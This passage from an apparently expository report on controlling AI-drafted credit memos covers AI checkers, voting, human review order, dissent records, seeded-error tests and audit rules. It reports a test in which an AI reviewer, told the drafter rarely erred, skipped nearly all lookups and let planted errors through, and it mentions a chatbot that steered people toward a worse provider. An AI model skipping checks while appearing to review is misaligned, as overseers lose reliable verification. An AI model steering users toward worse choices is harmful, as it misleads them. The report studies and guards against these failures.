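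With several checkers, the bank also has to decide whether one flag is enough or a majority must agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested majority voting on a task much like a support check, in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models came from seven families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, their votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time and the majority 77.7%.

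*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Voting can discard a correct flag that only one model raised. Showing the reviewer every flag is better, although the reviewer then also sees every model's false alarms. No way of combining models can reveal an error that all of them miss, and how often that happens depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model failed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test, but that a science test had no question that all of them got wrong.

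One accurate checker is enough for most full-tier memos. For the largest loans, the bank can add a second checker from another developer. Running the same model again is unlikely to help. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeats found no additional errors.

### When the checker expects a good draft

An AI checker can also check too little. Lijo tested this with short briefs that gave three figures for each of three companies, taken from their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some briefs contained one planted error. The AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each error that reached the client counted as 600.

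In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 draft briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about 7 fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. With the 3% rate, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, so the remaining errors were there because it hadn't looked up those lines.

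The reviewer was partly following its instructions. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check loses an expected 18 minutes (0.03 × 600), while nine lookups take 27 minutes. The mistake was in the information it received, but a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer labeled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still contained an error.

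This was a small test of one model with costs written into its instructions, but it suggests some inexpensive precautions. The bank can leave the drafting system's reputation out of the checker's instructions, require a lookup for every claim that could change the decision, and have software record the lookups. It should treat any claim marked "supported" without a lookup as unchecked.

Checking simple drafts may also cost more than it saves. Lijo found no natural errors in 140 briefs written by a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Having Haiku write the brief and Sonnet review it cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write it alone, and neither method let an error through. But copying nine figures into a brief is much easier than writing a credit memo, so this result may not apply to full-tier documents.

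### Before or after the reviewer reads

If the AI check comes first, the analyst can fix obvious mistakes before they take up the reviewer's time. The danger is that the reviewer relaxes because a machine has already checked the memo. Suppose the AI checker catches 70% of ordinary errors but no omissions, and the reviewer normally catches 41% of both. Suppose also that a relaxed reviewer catches only 10% of what the checker missed. If their misses are unrelated and the analyst corrects everything they find, the share of errors left would be:

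| Kind of error | Reviewer alone | AI check, then a careful reviewer | AI check, then a relaxed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 59% | 18% | 27% |
| Omissions | 59% | 59% | 90% |

Even with a relaxed reviewer, the bank would catch more ordinary errors than before. But it would miss more omissions, and a missing fact could be what makes the loan bad.

Changing how the checker's results are shown to the reviewer can reduce this danger. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared with practice,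 so it may not last for experienced credit reviewers.

Jain and colleagues also divided the work between the AI fact-checker and people according to the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority view of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. When people judged those sentences, seeing the evidence but not the AI's verdict, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. A bank could send uncertain claims to the reviewer first. It should not let the AI settle the decisive claims alone, because a confident model can still be wrong.

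A reviewer who reads the draft before the AI check forms their own view, but spends time on mistakes that software could have removed. A sensible compromise is to run the AI check first and let the analyst correct the draft, but hide the checker's results on the decisive claims until the reviewer has recorded their own figures. The reviewer can then compare their figures with the checker's results and investigate any difference.

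### Why a person still signs

An AI checker can report that a ratio breaches a covenant, but it can't take responsibility for the loan or explain the approval to an examiner two years later. Where rules require a registered principal's approval or make a senior manager accountable, that principal or manager must be a person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems that write software, recommends using automated checks to direct people's attention while leaving the decision to a named person.

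A model can also suggest whether the $4 million of costs will recur and write arguments against the loan, but someone with authority has to decide whether those arguments are good enough to stop the loan.

The reviewer's statement should therefore keep the two kinds of work apart. For example:

> An AI checker compared all 50 claims with the deal file and flagged six. I read the evidence for those six and agreed with the checker on two. I recalculated the covenant ratio myself before seeing the checker's result.

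## Recording dissent

A reviewer may recalculate the covenant ratio and still not get the memo changed, because the analyst disagrees or because the committee accepts 3.9 and wants to lend anyway. A dissent record shows the objection to the people making the decision and requires someone to answer it before the bank lends.

### What belongs in the record

The record should cover four kinds of disagreement:

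- A reviewer disputes something in the AI draft, and the analyst won't change it. If the analyst accepts the correction at once, the evidence of review is enough.
- Two reviewers disagree with each other. The record gives both opinions.
- A person overrides a model's recommendation. For example, the AI memo recommends lending and the credit officer recommends refusal. The record should give both recommendations and the officer's reason.
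- A committee member votes against the decision. Minutes often give only the count, which is no help to anyone who later wants to know what the member was worried about.

If a person examines a flag from an AI checker, agrees with it and can't get the memo changed, they should record the objection as dissent under their own name. Until someone agrees with the flag, it isn't dissent, because nobody holds the view. Recording every flag would soon make the real objections hard to find among the false alarms.

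### The form, filled in for the loan memo

Suppose the reviewer has already approved the first draft when the junior analyst objects to the 3.1 ratio. The bank corrects it, and the new draft recommends lending the full $20 million with a looser covenant limit of 4.5 times reported earnings. A committee member then objects to the looser limit. The two entries might read:

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
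|---|---|---|
| Raised by, and when | Junior analyst, 3 March | Committee member, 10 March |
| Claim or conclusion disputed | Net debt is 3.1 times earnings, within the limit of 3.5 | A limit of 4.5 is safe because last year's $4 million of costs will not recur |
| Ground | The loan agreement uses reported earnings, not adjusted earnings | Management has called similar costs one-off before |
| Evidence | The clause that defines earnings, and the accounts showing $16 million | The two previous years' accounts, with "one-off" costs of $3 million and $5 million |
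| Severity | Critical: the loan would breach the covenant at the first test | Major: the borrower would have little room for a bad year |
| Change requested | Correct the ratio and reconsider the recommendation | Lend $14 million under the existing limit |
| Response | Accepted: ratio changed to 3.9, recommendation rewritten | Not accepted: management attributes the costs to a factory closure, now complete |
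| Resolved by, and when | Head of credit review, 5 March | Committee chair, 12 March, after a vote of 4 to 1 |
| What to check later | Nothing | "One-off" costs in next year's accounts: the member expects at least $3 million, management less than $1 million |

The person who resolves an objection should not be the person whose work it disputes. The response also has to address the stated reason for the objection. "Management is experienced" would not answer the second entry, because the member objected that management has been wrong about these costs before.

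The severity field should include a reason, which can often be a short calculation. With net debt of $62 million and a covenant limit of 4.5 times earnings, earnings can fall to about $13.8 million. A further fall of 14% would breach the covenant if the costs recur and earnings stay at $16 million, compared with a fall of 31% if the costs disappear and earnings rise to $20 million.

The last field turns the member's opinion into a prediction. Nobody could prove the member right or wrong on 12 March, but next year's accounts will help show whether the member was right.

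### The order of events

For a full-tier document, the bank could follow these steps:

1. Before any discussion, each committee member privately writes down a provisional vote, the facts behind it and what would change their mind. Nobody sees the others' answers until everyone has finished.
2. Anyone who worked on the memo can enter an objection until a fixed deadline, such as noon on the day before the meeting.
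3. The person responsible for the memo answers each objection in writing.
4. The committee reads the objections and answers, and discusses them before it votes. The chair speaks last.
5. Members vote at the same time. Anyone who votes against adds a ground or confirms an earlier entry.
6. On a date that the committee sets at the meeting, someone outside the lending team compares the predictions with what happened.

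The first step is a commit-first protocol, in which people record their own view before they see anyone else's. The bank can apply it to the AI system as well as to colleagues by giving members the accounts and loan terms first, and showing them the AI memo's recommendation only after they have recorded their views. This may reduce the influence of a starting figure, which affected the teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment.

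When members vote at the same time, they cannot follow whoever votes first. Expert panels that advise on new drugs made more accurate recommendations when members voted this way. The drugs they backed were less likely to have safety problems later.

### Rules on disagreement in auditing

PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the standard on audit documentation, already requires auditors to record in the audit file any disagreements about final conclusions on significant matters, and the basis for resolving them. This includes disagreements with outside experts the team consulted. A team member who still disagrees with the conclusion should document that personally.

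The file must also contain significant information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusion. For the loan memo, the equivalent would be keeping the two earlier years' accounts in the file even though the committee decided the costs would not recur. Without them, a later reader would see only the evidence that supported the committee's decision.

AS 1215 limits how auditors can change their files after an audit. They have 14 days after the report's release to assemble the final file. After that, they may add to it but not delete anything, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason. They must normally keep the file for seven years. A bank could similarly lock its dissent record when the committee votes, so that nobody can soften or sharpen an objection once they know how the loan turned out.

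A second standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, gives one person's disagreement much more force. It requires an engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor from outside the audit team, to evaluate the team's main judgements. The audit firm can't let the client use its report until this reviewer approves. The reviewer can't approve if they know of a significant deficiency, such as a conclusion without enough evidence. If they withhold approval, the file should give their reasons.

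In an audit, a team member's objection goes on file, while the quality reviewer's objection stops the report. A bank needs to decide in advance what effect each kind of objection will have. One reasonable rule is that a critical objection to a fact stops the memo until someone checks the source, while an objection to a judgement goes to the committee, which can outvote it. Under this rule, the junior analyst could hold up the loan only until someone read the disputed clause, and the committee member couldn't block it alone.

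The audit rule lets a quality reviewer stop a report, but evidence on how well the rule works is mixed. The PCAOB staff review *Engagement Quality Review* found that quality reviewers got involved earlier in audits and that audit quality improved somewhat after the standard took effect, though the staff caution that they have no causal evidence. Compliance Week's *PCAOB: Auditors ‘falling short’ on engagement quality reviews* reports that 42% of the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022 drew criticism of their quality control over these reviews.

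### Rules on overriding a model

SEC Rule 17g-2 requires credit-rating agencies to record the reason when a final rating differs materially from the one a quantitative model implied. The requirement applies when the model was a substantial part of rating an asset-backed security, an investment that pays out from a pool of loans or other assets (Code of Federal Regulations, *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations*, 2016).

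The SEC explained its reasons in *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009). An analyst might move a rating because of a legitimate factor that the model ignored, or because the client paying for the rating wanted a better one. Without a record, an examiner may be unable to tell which reason applied. A bank has the same problem when a credit officer overrules an AI memo that recommends refusing a loan to an important client.

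The SEC first proposed the rule for all credit ratings. Rating agencies and others objected that it would give models too much weight and discourage analysts from using their judgement, and the SEC narrowed it to structured finance, where models matter more. The rating agencies decide which models are a substantial part of the process and how large a difference is material.

The agencies' objection also applies to AI drafts. If a credit officer has to give a written reason for rejecting the AI's recommendation but not for accepting it, accepting is less work. As in Beck and colleagues' experiment, that could lead people to accept more errors. The bank can reduce the imbalance by requiring a one-sentence reason for the final recommendation in both cases.

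European banks that use their own models to rate borrowers must document each override of a model and who was responsible, then analyse how the affected loans performed. The analysis must include results for each person who made overrides. A question-and-answer page from the EBA, the EU's banking authority, quotes these requirements from Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation.

The Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* reproduces guidelines that tell banks to compare a model's predictive power before and after overrides. If the overrides make predictions significantly worse, the bank should fix the way it uses them. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to recalibrate or replace a model if people often make material overrides to it. A high override rate can therefore be a sign of a bad model or of bad overrides, and a bank can tell which only by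 checking the outcomes.

### Comparing objections with outcomes

The outcome of a single loan is weak evidence of whether an objection was sound. The borrower might repay the $20 million loan because sales happened to grow, even though the "one-off" costs recur every year. The committee member would then have been right about the costs but wrong about the default. It is fairer to check first whether the reason for the objection was correct, and then, separately, whether the borrower repaid the loan.

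Even a few years of data may not be enough to judge objections to loans by whether the loans default. Suppose 5% of a bank's loans default, and members objected to 20 of the loans it made. One default among the 20 would be normal. Three, a rate of 15%, would be weaker evidence that the objectors know something than it appears, because the chance of at least three defaults would be about 7.5% even if the objections were worthless. Predictions about costs, sales or covenant tests can be checked sooner, because every loan produces results to compare them with.

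The comparison also leaves out the loans that the bank refused because of an objection, since it rarely learns how those borrowers fared.

Recording dissent can be pointless if the retention period is too short. The Code of Federal Regulations requires rating agencies to keep their record of a departure from the model for three years. A bank that used the same period for a five-year loan would destroy the record of an objection before the loan fell due, so it should keep the record at least until the loan is repaid.

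### How disagreement helps a group

Disagreement can help a group find an answer that none of its members has. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates. In most groups, each person received some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had. The shared facts pointed to the wrong candidates, so the members had to pool what they knew to identify the right one, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile.

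A credit committee can face the same problem. One person has read the loan agreement, another remembers last year's costs and a third knows that an important customer is unhappy. Each may think the loan is sound based on the facts they have.

| Situation before discussion | Groups | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |
| Hidden profile, and all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
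| Hidden profile, and members disagreed but none was right | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Hidden profile, and members disagreed and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |

In the third row, the dissenters were wrong and their groups still did better. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that started in agreement. One group that agreed from the start only compared preferences and chose the members' common favourite without mentioning any facts. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

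A 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no such benefit. Of the groups with conflicting information, 12% chose correctly, compared with 24% of those without. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the conflicting information did not reliably produce the intended disagreement. Participants in their own experiment also knew that their task had a correct answer, whereas a committee deciding whether a borrower's costs will recur can't be sure that its question has one.

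These results affect the design of the private views in step 1. Groups do badly when they bargain over preferences before exchanging information, and a list of provisional votes could encourage that. The chair should therefore read out the facts and doubts first and reveal the votes later.

### Real dissent and the devil's advocate

If nobody disagrees, the committee can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the proposal, whatever that person really thinks. Psychologists have compared this with real dissent and have mostly found that real dissent works better.

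Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others also favoured a low amount. In some versions, a third person argued for a high amount, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance and used the same ones in both cases. The participants then listed their thoughts.

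In that earlier work, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to find more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, went on to measure the number and quality of the solutions that people produced. They tested a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position, one who was known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. A real dissenter led to better results than all three, even the one who agreed with the position, which suggests that the assigned role itself weakens the effect.

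*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found a similar pattern among 201 experienced employees and managers working in groups of three. People tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The experiment measured what information the groups looked for, but not the quality of their decisions.

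A devil's advocate can still be better than no opposition. In a review of research on team conflict, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments in which Charles Schwenk found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because she compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter, while Schwenk compared one with no devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart also warn that the benefits of disagreement break down as conflict intensifies.

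Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that middle managers made better decisions with a devil's advocate than by seeking consensus, but were less willing to accept the result. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. In a bank where people resent being challenged, the technique might make them less likely to raise real objections later.

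Real and assigned dissent may work best together when a bank must decide whether to lend more to an existing borrower. People often put more resources into a failing course of action because they have already committed to it. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. The tendency to escalate was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

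In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a more demanding version used by an investment firm. After deciding to buy a stock, staff spend several days writing a memo on why the purchase is wrong, and then have to defend it under questioning. She thinks the effort brings the exercise closer to real dissent than a ten-minute debate would. That is plausible, but she supports it with an example rather than a test.

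For the largest loans, the bank should look for a real dissenter first. The private views will often reveal one. If they don't, the bank can ask an uninvolved colleague to spend a day writing the case against the loan, with the same pinpoint citations the memo needs.

### How much weight one vote should have

The effect of a recorded vote against a proposal depends on how many supporters the committee requires. Suppose each of five members has a 30% chance of supporting an investment, independently of the others. The chance of approval is 83% (1 − 0.7^5) if one supporter is enough, 16% if a majority is required, and 0.2% if all five must support it.

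Some investors choose the first rule. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) found in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* that a substantial share of prominent US venture capital firms let a single "champion" approve an early-stage investment, even if the other partners are less keen. The same firms switch to majority or unanimous votes for later stages. In a later version of the paper, *Catching outliers*, the firms say they use the champion rule to catch the rare company that does extraordinarily well. Such a company may look brilliant in one respect and flawed in others, so a majority could easily reject it.

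A lender is in the opposite position to a venture capital investor. A bank that earns a margin of 2% a year on a $20 million loan makes at most $400,000 a year, so losing half the loan would wipe out 25 years of that income. A credit committee therefore has more reason to worry about outvoting a lone sceptic than about outvoting a lone enthusiast, which is what a venture capital committee should worry about.

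Changing the voting rule may change the results less than the arithmetic suggests. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson let one supporter approve an investment because it had missed many companies that later succeeded. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) argues that a new voting threshold may not have the intended effect. One likely reason is that people adjust their votes. A member who knows that a single yes will commit the firm may say yes less often. Similarly, if a single no could block a loan, members might hesitate to object at all. This is another reason to let an objection block a decision only if it is factual and someone can check it quickly.

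### AI as the devil's advocate

A bank can also ask an AI model to write the case against the loan. This costs little, and no employee has to risk a promotion by objecting. If disagreement helps mainly by bringing out more facts, as in the hiring experiment, a model that searches the deal file for reasons to refuse could provide part of the benefit. But everyone knows that the model is arguing on instruction, and human devil's advocates did worse under that condition.

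How the bank words the request matters a great deal. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) tested nine OpenAI models on ten investment scenarios, sending each model 900 prompts. The models evaluated identical financial information differently depending on whether the researchers presented it positively or negatively. The effect was strongest for client retention and for drawdowns, which are falls in a portfolio's value from its peak. Defining this bias in the prompt hardly reduced it. Presenting both the positive and negative sides reduced it most, and using a separate model to detect and rewrite slanted prompts also helped in most cases.

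An analyst who asks only for "the risks of this loan" will probably get a gloomier assessment than the facts justify. It is better to ask for the strongest case for and against the loan, drawn from the same documents, with a pinpoint citation for every fact. The committee should see the two cases side by side.

Members should write down their own views before they read the AI-generated material. The chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment steered people towards the worse provider as readily as the better one, so a well-written AI objection could lead members to reject a good loan. If a member finds one of the AI's arguments convincing, they can check the source and record the objection as their own. That member then has to defend it and can answer questions about it.

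### Whether writing dissent down improves decisions

The experiments on hiring, compensation and investment compared groups that disagreed with groups that agreed, or real dissenters with appointed ones. None compared a group that kept a written record with one that only argued aloud, so the results can't show that recording dissent on a form improves decisions.

The audit rules come closer because they require written records. But AS 1220 combines this requirement with an independent review and a power to withhold approval. Even if AS 1220 made audits better, the staff review could not show how much of the improvement came from the written records.

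The case for recording dissent therefore rests on how it changes the discussion. Disagreement helped the hiring groups because members heard it before they chose. An objection that a junior analyst makes only to one colleague doesn't help the committee, but a form that delivers it before the vote could. A form filed after the vote can't improve that decision, although it may help with the next one.

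### Objections to keeping a record

A written objection could become evidence against the bank if the loan fails, and a bank that ignored a specific warning will look worse than one that never received it. But colleagues have often already put their doubts in emails or chat messages with no answer beside them, and a dissent record would at least include the bank's reasons for going ahead. Staff can limit the risk by sticking to facts and clauses, avoiding accusations, and sending legal questions to the lawyers separately. The bank should fix its retention period in advance, and nobody should delete entries when a dispute looks likely.

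The greater danger for the analyst is retaliation, because a manager can easily punish a named objector for delaying a deal. The analyst should instead be able to send the entry to the head of credit review, who can show the committee the reason for the objection and the evidence without the name. This works well for factual objections, because anyone can check them against the loan agreement. It works less well for opinions, which members may want to question, and in a small team colleagues may still guess who objected. The bank's personnel department can also check for retaliation by comparing the later pay and promotions of people who object with those of their colleagues.

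People may also object out of habit. If every memo has to include a dissent, someone will write that "economic conditions may worsen", which is true of every loan. The bank should not set a quota for dissents, and the head of credit review should return any dissent that does not give a specific reason and evidence.

Members may also object to protect themselves. Someone who files a warning about every loan can claim to have foreseen any problem. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models a related incentive, in which experts' reputations suffer if they voted for an innovation that later fails, as on a committee that approves drugs. In the standard version of the model, a large committee still makes good use of its members' knowledge as long as this penalty is not too great. To keep the penalty small, the bank can review the predictions of members who supported a loan as well as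 those who opposed it, and count warnings about problems that never occurred.

Dissent takes time, too. In the hiring experiment it added about 11 minutes, which would be 55 minutes of staff time for a committee of five. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found that groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan than groups using dialectical inquiry, a debate between two opposing plans. An hour of staff time is justified for a $20 million loan but not for a travel budget, so the full procedure belongs only in the full tier. The deadline for objections also stops a member from raising an old doubt at the last minute to postpone the vote.

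If the record shows no dissent, the members may have agreed or may have kept quiet. The bank can require each member to choose one of three statements before the vote: "I object", "I have no objection" or "I have not read enough to judge". If three of the five members expressed doubts privately in step 1 but none of them then objected, the chair should ask what changed their minds. A member who gave way to pressure will find this harder to answer than one who was persuaded by the factory closure.

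## Measuring whether the controls work

Even if every credit memo has citations, a signature and a dissent record, a bank may not know how many errors reach its committee. Its ordinary records show the errors that reviewers correct but not the ones they miss, so the bank can't use them to calculate what share of errors reviewers catch.

The bank can plant errors and count how many reviewers find, have someone search approved memos again, or compare what two independent reviewers found.

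### Measures that look better than they are

A bank could report that reviewers signed all 200 of last year's full-tier memos, that 98% of the memos had pinpoint citations, and that staff logged 14 dissents, even if half of the memos had confused adjusted earnings with reported earnings.

| Measure | Why it can mislead | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents signed | A reviewer can sign without opening a source | Share of seeded errors that reviewers find |
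| Share of documents with citations | The cited page may not support the claim | Share of sampled citations that pass a support check |
| Number of dissents | A rise may mean more open discussion or worse memos | Share of objections answered before the vote, and share of factual objections that proved right |
| Number of errors corrected | Thirty corrections are excellent if there were 32 errors and poor if there were 100 | Corrections as a share of all errors |

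*Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026), a developer's account of AI systems for finance teams, separates claims that the software blocked or revised before answering from unsupported claims that reached the user. A bank needs to count both. If reviewers correct fewer errors than last year, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking, and the bank can tell which only by counting the errors that got through.

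### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the bank puts in a document on purpose. The safest place for one is a replica, such as an old memo with new names and dates, because nobody will lend money on it. The test could run as follows:

1. A test manager outside the lending team chooses errors similar to those the bank has found in its own memos.
2. A second person confirms that the original memo is correct and that each change makes it wrong.
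3. The test manager sends clean and altered memos, with their sources, through the reviewers' usual queue. Reviewers know that the bank runs such tests, but not when.
4. The test manager counts an error as caught only if the reviewer identifies the wrong claim and gives a valid reason.
5. Afterwards, the test manager shows reviewers what they missed and deletes the replicas.

Step 4 prevents lucky guesses from counting. In Ren and colleagues' study of altered loan documents, reviewers marked 15 files as suspicious, but for three they pointed to something that was also in the genuine original.

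For the choice of errors, a bank can adapt the design of *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tested AI systems on scientific papers. The researchers made one clean copy of each paper and three copies with four errors each, one of each type. Across the three copies, each type appeared once at each of three levels of severity. The clean copy showed how often a system raised false alarms. For a credit memo, the errors might be:

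| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Adjusted earnings in a covenant ratio | Cash flow in place of earnings | Revenue in place of earnings |
| Period | Year to September in place of year to December | The previous year's figure | A quarterly figure presented as annual |
| Calculation | 3.4 where the inputs give 3.6 | 2.6 | 36 |
| Omission | A disputed tax bill in a footnote | The planned departure of the largest customer | All existing bank debt |

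People remember what they have read, so each reviewer should see only one version of any memo. The bank can use four different memos and rotate the versions among reviewers.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a figure was taken from another company, which left the same number in the brief twice, but only 44% to 67% of errors of other types. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers. The seven that every AI system missed were all omissions. The bank should therefore report a catch rate for each type of error as well as an average.

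A report on the controls should give each catch rate along with the number of errors it is based on. If reviewers find 28 of 40 seeded errors, the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 82%.

Reviewers may recognise replicas. A bank can instead plant an error in a memo that it is really considering, which is more realistic but could cause the very mistake the controls exist to prevent. It would need these safeguards:

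- The test manager keeps a locked clean version and a list of every change.
- Software stops the altered version from going to the committee, even if the reviewer signs it.
- At least one working day before the committee receives its papers, the test manager reveals the error, and the reviewer checks and signs the clean version.
- Software searches the committee's papers for every seeded error before releasing them.
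- Nobody plants errors in source documents, accounting records or anything meant for clients, regulators or the public.

A bank that can't guarantee all five should use only replicas.

### Blind re-audit of approved documents

In a re-audit, an auditor looks for natural errors that every control missed. The re-audit is blind if the auditor doesn't know who reviewed the memo, what they found or how the loan has performed since.

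1. The bank defines the group of documents, such as all full-tier memos approved last quarter, and decides what escape rate it would accept. The escape rate is the share of documents that still contain an error when the committee decides.
2. Software picks memos at random.
3. An auditor who had no part in the loan receives the approved memo and the sources.
4. The auditor reads the sources first, writes down the decisive figures and facts, and then compares them with the memo.
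5. The analyst and reviewer can contest a finding before a third person rules on it.
6. For each confirmed error, the auditor identifies every control that missed it.

The random choice in step 2 is essential. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners, lets them hand-pick risky files to look for problems, but not to estimate an error rate. It also forbids them to change the acceptable error rate after selecting the sample.

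Step 4 helps the auditor find omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal work, points out that a checker can find omissions only by redoing the work. It also rightly argues that statistics can't show that an individual AI-generated document is reliable. A low escape rate would not prove that the next loan memo is sound, but the bank needs the rate to judge its review process, which handles many memos.

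US mortgage lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company, already do something similar. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires them to pick loans at random at least once a month and review the full files. They can choose 10% of their loans or a statistically valid sample. They must also examine loans that look risky, but these can't replace the random sample.

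Auditors miss errors too. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* tells lenders to recheck 10% of an outside firm's work each month if they hire one for these reviews.

### Whether the bank caught the error in time

The bank's software should record when someone first flagged an error, when the analyst corrected it, when the committee received the corrected memo, when it voted, and when the bank paid out the loan. People shouldn't enter these times by hand, because they may misremember or backdate them.

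Suppose the reviewer flags the 3.1 ratio at 4 pm on 11 March. The committee votes on the old version at 10 am the next day, and the analyst corrects the ratio that afternoon. This would register as a success in a count of errors found, although the committee voted on the wrong number.

| When the correction reached the committee | How to count the error |
|---|---|
| Before the vote | Caught |
| After the vote, but before the bank signed the loan agreement | Escaped, but the committee can vote again |
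| After the bank signed or paid out | Escaped, and the bank may have to renegotiate |

Mortgage lenders make the same distinction. Fannie Mae's *Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires people who did not work on the loan to check it separately, early enough for staff to correct errors before closing. In *Beyond the Guide* (2023), the "defect capture rate" reflects how many of the defective loans the lender's checks found before funding.

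A bank can easily overstate its capture rate. Suppose its committee approves 400 memos, and reviewers corrected errors in 60 of them before the vote. A random re-audit of 100 approved memos finds errors in five, which suggests about 20 flawed memos among the 400. The capture rate is then about 60 out of 80, or 75%, assuming that the corrected memos are now sound. Calculating it as 60 out of 65 would give 92%, which is too high because the auditor checked only a quarter of the memos.

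### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

The bank can also apply the earlier two-reviewer estimate to a whole batch of memos. The estimate uses the overlap between the reviewers' independent findings. According to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025), the mathematician George Pólya described the method for proofreaders in 1975.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch of memos and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20. The general formula multiplies the two reviewers' counts and divides by the overlap:

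12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the estimate for small samples, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end. With it, the estimated total is 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or 19.4 errors.

Shared blind spots can make the estimate much too low. Suppose the memos also contain ten omissions that neither reviewer would notice. The counts and the estimate stay the same, but there are really 30 errors and 14 remain.

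*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested capture-recapture methods on software requirements documents with known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. A bank with two reviewers should therefore read an estimate of four remaining errors as "probably at least four".

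False findings make the estimate too high. If three of the first reviewer's 12 findings were not errors, the correct estimate would be 9 × 10 ÷ 6, or 15. Someone needs to confirm each finding before counting it.

### The escape rate through several controls

An error reaches the decision only if every control misses it. If q is the share of drafts with an error, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the shares of errors that three controls miss, the escape rate is:

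q × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Suppose 40% of drafts contain one error. The AI checker misses 30% of errors, the reviewer 60% (about the same share as the managers missed in Wiles and colleagues' experiment) and the committee 80%. The escape rate is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 5.8%.

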